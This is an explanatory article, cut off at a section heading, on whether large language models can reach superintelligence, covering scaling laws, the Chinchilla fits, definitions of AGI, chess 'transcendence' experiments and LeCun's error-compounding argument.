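# Can large language models lead to superintelligence? The debate over scaling, memory, agents and other routes

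## What the question means and how today's language models work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text and then usually train further for other purposes. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. In a few years, LLMs have gone from producing passable paragraphs to writing software and proving theorems. Some researchers expect such systems to exceed people at nearly all intellectual work, perhaps soon and with existing methods. Others think these systems lack something essential, and a few of them have raised large sums to build a different kind of machine.

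The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody knows yet and partly about what words mean. Understanding either part requires some knowledge of what happens inside an LLM when someone uses it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types a list of house sizes and prices that stops before the last price: 900 square feet, $180,000; 1,200 square feet, $240,000; 1,500 square feet. The model has to continue the list.

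Software first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole word but sometimes part of a word or a few digits, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The network takes in the sequence of numbers and transforms it, layer by layer, through arithmetic with its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer. Today's leading LLMs use a 2017 network design called the transformer, in which the processing of each token draws on the tokens before it. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In this case the tokens that spell out $300,000 should get high probabilities and most others should be close to zero. The software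 picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the network produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

The weights start out random and get their values in pretraining, the first and broadest training stage. The developers feed the network an enormous body of text, and at each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its error at that position is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and training moves on to more text. In an interview covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*,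 Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and a prominent critic of LLMs, said that a typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. He estimated that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the text on the public internet.

The network can find the pattern even though nobody programmed a rule about floor area into it and this particular list of houses may never have appeared in its training text. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, recalls a similar result from around the time of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model house costs and square footage, and it completed the pattern, in effect doing a linear regression. "Not great, but it does it," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to information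 in the text it is given without any change to its weights. The amount of text it can take into account at one time is its context window. Amodei speaks of windows of a million tokens, which is several long novels.

The conversation doesn't change the model's weights. If the user starts a new one and asks about the third house, the model has no record of it unless the surrounding software saved the list and pastes it back in. People can remember a conversation afterward, and since 2025 critics have cited the models' lack of lasting learning more often than any other gap. Amodei concedes that models also learn far less from each example than people do, since pretraining takes trillions of tokens and no person encounters trillions of words. He calls this a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter, because a trained model adapts quickly within its context window. He thinks pretraining falls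 somewhere between human evolution and human learning.

### What reinforcement learning and an agent loop add

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. So developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. For mathematics and programming the scoring can be automatic, since a program can compare a result with the known answer or run the code. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the house example, such training would favour attempts that first work out $200 per square foot and then multiply by 1,500, if those attempts reach the right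 number more often.

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts what a person wrote next, whereas reinforcement learning scores it on whether its output works, and output that works can in principle be something no person has written. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), observes that over the previous year the later training stages, which include reinforcement learning, had begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or even more.

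An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out commands in the model's output and adds the results to the context window. Asked to value every house in a town, an agent might fetch the sales records, write a program to fit a curve to them, run it, get an error message, correct the program and run it again. The network still produces one token at a time, as it did with the list of three houses, but some of those tokens now form commands, and the results affect which tokens come next. So although it is accurate to say that an LLM "only predicts the next token", that description is a poor guide to what a 2026 system can do. Genewein and colleagues note, however, that current models still struggle with robust decision-making in interactive environments, among other things.

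### Superintelligence and AGI

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. Wikipedia quotes a later wording of his that replaces "practically every field" with "virtually all domains of interest". Both versions require superhuman ability across a wide range of fields. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is far from superintelligent because it is superhuman only at Go.

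Bostrom's definition does not specify how a superintelligence is built. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, so the definition does not rule LLMs in or out. It does exclude companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

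Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, but it has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes this definition alongside many others, including one that defines AGI as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, whatever the system can already do. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

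*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most explicit measure, a psychological one. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term storage of new memories.

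A future system that scores 100% on this scale would be AGI by definition, but it would not have to be better than a well-educated adult at anything. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring a superhuman aggregate of everyone's skills. Such a system could do competent work in any office without ever having an idea that would impress a good physicist. A system could also meet OpenAI's definition by outperforming ordinary workers at most paid jobs, yet still be worse than the best people in many of them. Genewein and colleagues describe the largest gap between AGI and superintelligence. Their superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

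The order can also reverse. A system with perfect marks for everything except memory storage would score 90% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. That scale treats lasting memory as part of general intelligence, whereas OpenAI's doesn't require it, since a machine without such memory might find other ways to do the work.

When people use these words loosely, they end up arguing even though they agree on what happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians ran the proof's 17 million lines of code through several proof-checking programs and reported that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Elon Musk declared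 that superintelligence had arrived. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that there was still no fully autonomous driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice.

LeCun's post did not dispute the proof. By Bostrom's definition, Musk spoke too soon, because success in one hard field isn't success in practically every field. LeCun's example doesn't settle much either, because driving is largely a physical skill, and a machine that lacked it might still outdo every scientist and diplomat. His complaint is about how much practice a machine needs to learn a skill, which bears only indirectly on superintelligence.

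### Four positions

The scaling view holds that more computing power and more data, with today's methods, will be enough to reach superintelligence. Amodei is its clearest proponent. In a 2017 internal document on what he called the "big blob of compute", he argued that clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and some numerical techniques to keep training stable. "It's a hypothesis I still hold," he told Patel, and he now applies it to reinforcement learning as well as to pretraining. He put the chance of having "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Part of his remaining doubt concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. His phrase doesn't quite fit Bostrom's definition, since a large number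 of genius-level copies might resemble the scientific community more than a single superior intellect. It would fit the definition used by Genewein and colleagues, which allows a collective of millions of instances to count as one superintelligence.

The extension view holds that an LLM will suffice once it has more parts, such as a lasting memory. Genewein and colleagues come close to this view. They report a relatively broad consensus that the current approach falls short of human-level AGI, and they expect some of the additions now being studied to prove necessary, including continual learning (the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier ones). They class these additions as evolutions of the current paradigm and reserve the term "paradigm shift" for wholly new architectures or training procedures. They see no fundamental theoretical barrier to reaching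 superintelligence from the current paradigm with these additions, though they call the arguments for this incomplete and inconclusive.

In the successor view, LLMs may never become superintelligent themselves, but they will speed up the research that finds what does. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, wrote that the methods behind it should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He doesn't say in that post whether the resulting AI would still be an LLM, so he expresses only part of the successor view there.

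LeCun holds the replacement view that superintelligence needs a different kind of system, to which LLMs contribute little. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported that he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, and his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build them. According to the podcast notes *EP20* (2025), he rejects not just scaling as a path to superintelligence but also training LLMs on synthetic data and inventing new refinements of reinforcement learning.

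A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, someone can think that scaling will probably suffice and that, if it doesn't, the scaled-up models will identify what was missing. The replacement view is the hardest to combine with the others.

### What counts as an LLM

Suppose that some years from now, developers pretrain a transformer on text, give it reinforcement learning and put it to work. Every night, further training adjusts its weights based on what it did that day, so after a year it knows its job as well as an experienced worker would. Suppose it also comes to surpass the best people in practically every field.

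Ruth and Omar agree on all of these facts. Ruth says that an LLM has become superintelligent, because the network first learned to predict tokens and then received further training, as every LLM does, although in this case the further training never stopped. Omar says that LLMs failed, as he had always predicted. He defines an LLM as a network with fixed weights, so he credits the success to a continually learning agent that began as an LLM. If they had bet in 2026 on whether LLMs would lead to superintelligence, each would now think they had won.

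Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison between LLMs and an idealised learning machine should use an LLM's architecture and training algorithm together, rather than the trained LLM. "LLM" can thus mean either a training method or the network it produces. The claim "An LLM can't retain what it learns on the job" is close to a tautology when applied to the trained network, because nobody updates its weights, at least if it has no outside store of notes. Whether the claim is true of the training method is an open empirical question, because the algorithm that set the weights could in principle go on changing them. If an LLM is any network that began with next-token prediction, Ruth is right, and the interesting question becomes how much has to change after that.

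Some outcomes would settle the bet despite the ambiguity. Omar would lose if a model with fixed weights and a very long context window became superintelligent, and Ruth would lose if systems like LeCun's became superintelligent while everything that grew out of text prediction had stalled. Most of the extension view lies between these two cases, where a prediction about "LLMs" means little until the person making it says which changes to the system would still leave it an LLM.

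## 2019 to 2022: the case that scale is enough

The scaling view is older than ChatGPT and comes partly from a short essay that never mentions large language models. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computing power had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. His explanation was mostly economic. The price of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them will stay the same. On a fixed computer, the obvious way to improve a chess program is to build in more knowledge of chess, but a few years later, faster computers let a program that examines more positions overtake it.

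That is roughly what happened in 1997, when a program based on massive search defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. Sutton tells similar stories about computer vision and about speech recognition, where statistical models beat programs that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

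This history is a reason to favor general methods, but it doesn't show which one will work. It also supports LLMs only in part. Next-token prediction is a general method that can use enormous amounts of computation, but Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and LLMs' training data is largely a record of what people have already discovered. Sutton later became a critic of LLMs.

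### How loss falls with size and data

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how this method responds to scale. They trained transformers ranging in size from 768 parameters (another word for weights) to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They tracked the loss, which is the error −log *p* described earlier, averaged over many tokens.

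When neither data nor computing power was the limit, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, whether the model was tiny or large. This kind of relationship is called a power law, and the group found similar ones for data and computing power. The shape of the network had only a slight effect, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40 with the number of parameters held fixed.

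A power law means diminishing returns, since each further 5% reduction in loss requires doubling the number of parameters. But the returns were predictable, so a company could train some small models, extend the trend line, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

The practical advice in that work turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in computing power mainly to enlarge the model, making it about 5.5 times as large but training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier group using the same training schedule for runs of every length, and partly to its smaller models.

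They tested this advice by training Chinchilla, a model that used the same computing power as the existing 280-billion-parameter model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

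Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters after training on *D* tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and it shrinks as the network grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. For example, such a predictor could not reliably guess the name that follows "The stranger's name was" at the start of a story.

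The fitted constants, before rounding, are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392, or about 0.085, and the data penalty is about 0.142. Adding E gives a loss of 1.921. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten divides the size penalty by 10^0.3392, which is 2.18, and the data penalty by 10^0.2849, which is 1.93. The table shows two such steps. Each step multiplies the computing power needed for training by about a hundred, because that power is roughly proportional to N × D.

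| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss (original fit) | Loss (corrected fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.806 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.018 | 0.038 | 1.750 | 1.848 |

The first tenfold step takes a hundred times more computation and lowers the loss by only 6%, but it halves the part of the loss that can be removed at all, from 0.227 to 0.113. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.6% to 16.4%, while an ideal predictor would reach only 18.4%. Training the model in the last row would take several times more text than LeCun's estimate for the whole public internet. This shortage of text became a pressing problem from 2024.

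The corrected column comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered the loss of about 240 of the models from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted this data badly because the curve-fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Those constants implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) give an optimum of about 20, in line with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. The correction therefore supports the main recommendation, but it changes E by more than the gain from the first step in the table.

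Training on 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the compute needed to reach a given training loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train small models on far more text than that, because small models cost less to run.

### From lower loss to general ability

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay about GPT-3, connected predicting text well to being intelligent, a link that isn't obvious. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, had expected the gains from scaling to be fading by that size, but they weren't. GPT-3 was also much better than GPT-2 at picking up new tasks from a few examples in its context window.

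The argument starts from the scaling laws, by which a model's loss, or error in predicting text, falls predictably as the model grows. Proponents argue that a model can keep lowering its loss only by capturing more of whatever produced the text. Early in training, the easiest improvements come from learning which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words occur together. After that, the remaining errors are of other kinds, such as having ice cream melt in a freezer or a character speak ten sentences after dying. To avoid these, the model needs something that functions as knowledge of physics or of the plot. People write about almost everything, so a model that keeps removing errors has to become competent at almost everything. In this view, general ability emerges because it is the easiest way to predict such varied text.

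Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is the claim that this is enough, given a suitable architecture. Gwern contrasts it with a weak version, attributed to DeepMind, in which researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one and scale each. The weak version is close to today's extension view.

There is good evidence that training on prediction can produce real computational mechanisms inside a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research on how a model predicts line breaks. The model represents features of the problem as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them in a way that amounts to multiplying or comparing numbers. Nobody designed this method, which arose because it helped the model predict where a line would end.

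The inference from lower loss to greater ability is much less secure. Loss is an average, and the errors that matter most barely affect it. For example, a model that chooses at random between "he" and "she" in the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things" is plainly missing something, yet Gwern calculated that fixing the problem would improve the average by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern took this as a reason for optimism, since the last small reductions in loss might bring most of what we call intelligence. But it also means that the formula can't be used to tell whether the improvement of 0.115 in the table corresponds to a major new ability or to a better memory for sports results.

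Gwern extrapolated the loss of a hypothetical GPT-4 with a thousand times GPT-3's computing power, but wrote "I don't know" about what such a model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues had also warned that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, and that whether lower loss helped on useful tasks still had to be tested. Chinchilla provided a fairly clean test because it beat Gopher with the same computing power, but the result shows only that the model that predicted text better also did better on the benchmarks of 2022.

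Gwern tried to make the argument more concrete by comparing models with people, putting human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asking how anyone could deny that a model that predicted text that well understood it. The test turned out to be too easy. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people and models on the same web text and found that people did worse than even GPT-2-large. Chinchilla probably passed Gwern's mark too. Its loss of 1.921 nats per token is about 0.64 bits per character if a token averages 4.3 characters, as it did in the data of Kaplan and colleagues. The two groups used different text, so the conversion is rough.

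Neither model could do most of what an educated person can. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the comparison with humans may be confounded because a model can store much more general knowledge, and that a model that predicts text better than people do may still plan badly. A model can make up for weak reasoning by knowing more facts and phrases, so its total loss can drop below a person's while it still makes mistakes that no person would.

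If the constant E really is the entropy of text, a model that reached it would have learned every regularity that helps with prediction, which is far more than any person knows, so E is less of a ceiling on intelligence than it can look. But nobody has measured E directly. It is estimated by fitting the curve to existing models, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the range of starting values in this widely used fitting procedure is itself "entirely heuristic". More importantly, the fit can't separate text that nobody could predict from patterns that a transformer would fail to learn at any size. Gwern had worried that abstraction might need an entirely different architecture. If that were true, the loss caused by the missing ability would be counted in E, and the curve would look just as smooth.

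### Can a predictor surpass the people it learned from?

Even if the argument is right and a model becomes an excellent predictor of human text, it might seem that the model could at best equal the people who wrote the text, so prediction could never lead to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. His example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write the entry "8633, 89, 97", the writer picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them, but the predictor sees 8633 and has to find its factors. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them from their product.

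More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A chemist can read a new compound's melting point off an instrument, but a model needs to know some chemistry to predict it. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement even beyond the level of the cleverest human author in the data.

Rewarding an ability in training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objected that nobody had given a reason to think these architectures could predict so well with a realistic size and amount of data. They surely can't in the case of factoring. Another reader thought it confused to call the model's task harder than being human, because brains also predict their sensory input and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting only the claim that a system trained to imitate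 text can't become smarter than the text. He is right about that, but his answer doesn't resolve the first objection, which only experience with actual models can settle.

A model may also be able to work out better answers than the ones it writes. A model that perfectly predicted the moves of weak chess players would play weak chess, because those players rarely make brilliant moves. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this limit and describes a way around it.

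Their mathematical setting has *k* experts, each of whom chooses an output *y* for a situation *x* with some probability f_i(y|x). A model that learns this data perfectly ends up with the average of the experts:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

If the model picks its outputs with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. The software can get around this limit by favouring the most probable option more strongly, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 it follows the learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks that option.

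If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% scatter over a dozen different mistakes, the model plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. At a temperature near 0, it plays that move every time, even though no individual player is that reliable. The model is in effect taking a plurality vote among the players, so mistakes that differ from player to player cancel out.

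To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess, taken from a database of about a billion games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of the games character by character, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then had each model play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

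At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a level of around 1500, so the model trained only on games by players rated 1000 or lower was about 500 points stronger than the best of those players. The advantage came mostly from a few critical positions. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average across that model's moves, but by more than 5 in some positions.

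The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players differ less in the moves they choose, and they found less variety in that dataset. A vote among players helps only if they make different mistakes, since a mistake that most of them make will win the vote.

The experiment refutes the claim that a model can never outperform everyone whose behaviour it learned to predict, but it gives little evidence that such a model could reach superintelligence. The best models played at about the level of the strongest players in the third dataset, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

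One of their theorems, which may matter more for LLMs, covers experts who are each excellent in one area and guess at random elsewhere. A model trained on all of them beats each of them overall if its temperature is low enough. An LLM might similarly combine a chemist's chemistry with a lawyer's law and surpass any single person in breadth. Bostrom's definition also requires a superintelligence to be much better than the best chemists at chemistry.

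### Which predictions held

The clearest success was the prediction that scaling would keep working. *larger language models may disappoint you*, written in the GPT-3 era, forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that their abstract reasoning would remain weak. That forecast is untenable now that LLMs write working software and prove theorems. Kaplan and colleagues were also too cautious about how far scaling could go. They conjectured that transformer language models might reach their maximum performance at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), though they said this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Chinchilla used about 6,800, and much more capable models followed.

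Other forecasts were less accurate. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that "big models may be more important than big data", which Chinchilla contradicted within about two years. Gwern thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an arms race, because too few laboratories believed in scaling. But Gwern also asked whether people would soon be discussing models 100 times larger, trained on text, video and images and combined with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks such as coding. An editor added the answer "Roughly, yes" in a note from October 2025.

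Reinforcement learning makes it hard to judge the strong scaling hypothesis. The models that did what sceptics had said they couldn't got much of their training from reinforcement learning, so their success can't show that predicting text alone would have been enough. Their success does fit Amodei's broader version, in which scale matters more than clever methods whatever the training objective.

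Early believers in scaling have since come to disagree about it. In 2019 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of neural networks, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He has since described 2020 to 2025 as the "age of scaling" and said that the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". An article in Transformer quotes the later remark but finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon.

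## 2022 to 2024: objections to next-token prediction

While scaling was producing better models, some researchers argued that predicting text one token at a time has limits that no amount of computing power will remove. LeCun made two of the best-known arguments, one about how LLMs generate text and one about the data they learn from. Others doubted that a text predictor could represent the world it writes about or reason through a problem that takes many steps.

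### Do small errors doom long answers?

At a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" is the technical term for the token-by-token writing described earlier. LeCun supposed that every token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that an answer never gets back in. The first token is then acceptable with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and an answer of *n* tokens with probability

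P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If *e* is one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two, is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. LeCun conceded that better training can lower *e*, but not to zero, so he wanted a system that doesn't write one token at a time.

The algebra is right, but its implications are less pessimistic than they seem, because small reductions in the error rate allow much longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate drops to 50%, which is about 0.69/e steps, where e is the error rate per step. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% extends that length from 69 steps to 693, and cutting it to 0.01% extends it to about 6,900. On an ordinary test, the last of these improvements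 would appear as a barely noticeable rise in the score from 99.9% to 99.99%.

The argument's weak point is its assumptions about errors. Miranda (2026) writes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent of each other, and that none of them can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*.

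Sinha and colleagues tested how errors accumulate over many turns, using a task that needs almost no intelligence. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of several five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for that many runs to fail.

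The error rate rose as the run went on, partly because the context got longer and partly because of the mistakes already in it. The researchers separated the two causes by writing false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more false totals they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled longer contexts better, but they were no better at handling the false totals. A plausible explanation is that these models were trained to continue text, and the most likely continuation of text full of errors contains more errors.

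*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports a similar effect that the mathematics doesn't explain. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. But the models predicted the last digit better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits of the product.

LeCun's formula is too optimistic if earlier errors make later ones more likely. In a simple model of this effect from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the error rate at step *t* is e(1 + c)^(t−1), where *e* is the error rate at the first step and *c* is the strength of the effect. If *e* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01, the rate rises to about 0.007 by step 200. These values are only an illustration, since nobody has fitted the model to data.

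The effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate when every earlier total in the record was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues think reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text toward getting the task right. They also note that the software removes the model's reasoning about earlier turns, which may help it treat each turn afresh.

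Being able to recover from errors changes the result much more than a lower error rate does. Suppose an answer goes off track with probability 0.001 per token, as before, but gets back on track with probability 0.01 per token. In the long run, the probability that it is on track is 0.01/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 91%, and this is the same after a million tokens as after 10,000. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes LeCun's argument but excludes recovery from the start, because under its measure of error, later tokens never undo an earlier mistake.

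How well LLMs recover from errors in practice depends on how they find out about them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) cites recent studies in which models mostly failed to correct themselves without outside feedback. The paper's own tests include models as old as GPT-3.5, so they are a poor guide to current ones. Agents often do get outside feedback, for example when a program crashes or a proof checker rejects a line.

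Another remedy is redundancy, which engineers used on unreliable hardware long before LLMs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied it to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^D − 1 moves with *D* disks, or 1,048,575 moves with 20. For each move, the researchers made separate calls to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and gave it only the position, the previous move and a written strategy. Their software discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

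If the right move has probability *p* and a single wrong move has the rest, the right one wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With *p* at 0.999 and *k* at 3, about one vote in a billion goes wrong, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be less than 1 in 10^455. As with the vote among chess players described earlier, this works only if the samples make different mistakes, and one of the million moves took 18 rounds to decide. It also matters where the voting happens, as Sinha and colleagues got little benefit from majority votes on answers that each covered many steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so their result shows that LLMs can carry out a very long plan but not that they can find one.

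Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, arguing that only 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive and the rest are nearly safe. This slows the decay, but it stays exponential unless the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text. They assume that it does but haven't measured it.

LeCun's argument still holds for mistakes that nothing catches. If one token in 100,000 introduces an unnoticed and irreparable mistake, the success rate is 90% at 10,000 tokens but 0.005% at a million, and an agent on a long project can easily write a million tokens. A wrong assumption in a business plan is that kind of mistake, but a wrong line in a formal proof can be caught and fixed, which is why the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof could all be valid. Under the original formula, a 50% chance of that would require an error rate of about one in 25 million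 lines. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that LeCun was still declaring these models doomed in September 2025.

### Shortcuts during training

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* raises a deeper objection, that training a model to predict the next token can fail to teach it the task at all. The compounding argument, by contrast, assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and makes only occasional mistakes.

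A model gets a shuffled list of the road segments on a map and has to write out the route from a town to a goal. Several roads leave the town and never meet again, and only one leads to the goal. The route is easy to find by working backward from the goal. In training, however, the model sees the correct route so far whenever it predicts the next stop. From the second stop on, it can look up the one segment that continues from where it is, without considering the goal. This shortcut fits almost all the training data and removes most of the pressure to learn anything better. Only the first stop requires planning, and the model never learns to choose it, so with five roads it would be right about a fifth of the time.

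Both a transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in this way. Training the model to predict several future tokens at once fixed the problem in some settings, and DeepSeek used a version of that idea for its V3 model in 2024. Reinforcement learning also avoids the shortcut, because it scores a complete answer that the model wrote without being shown part of the correct one. The experiment is therefore evidence against pure next-token training, which is no longer how developers produce their best models.

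### Does text contain enough information?

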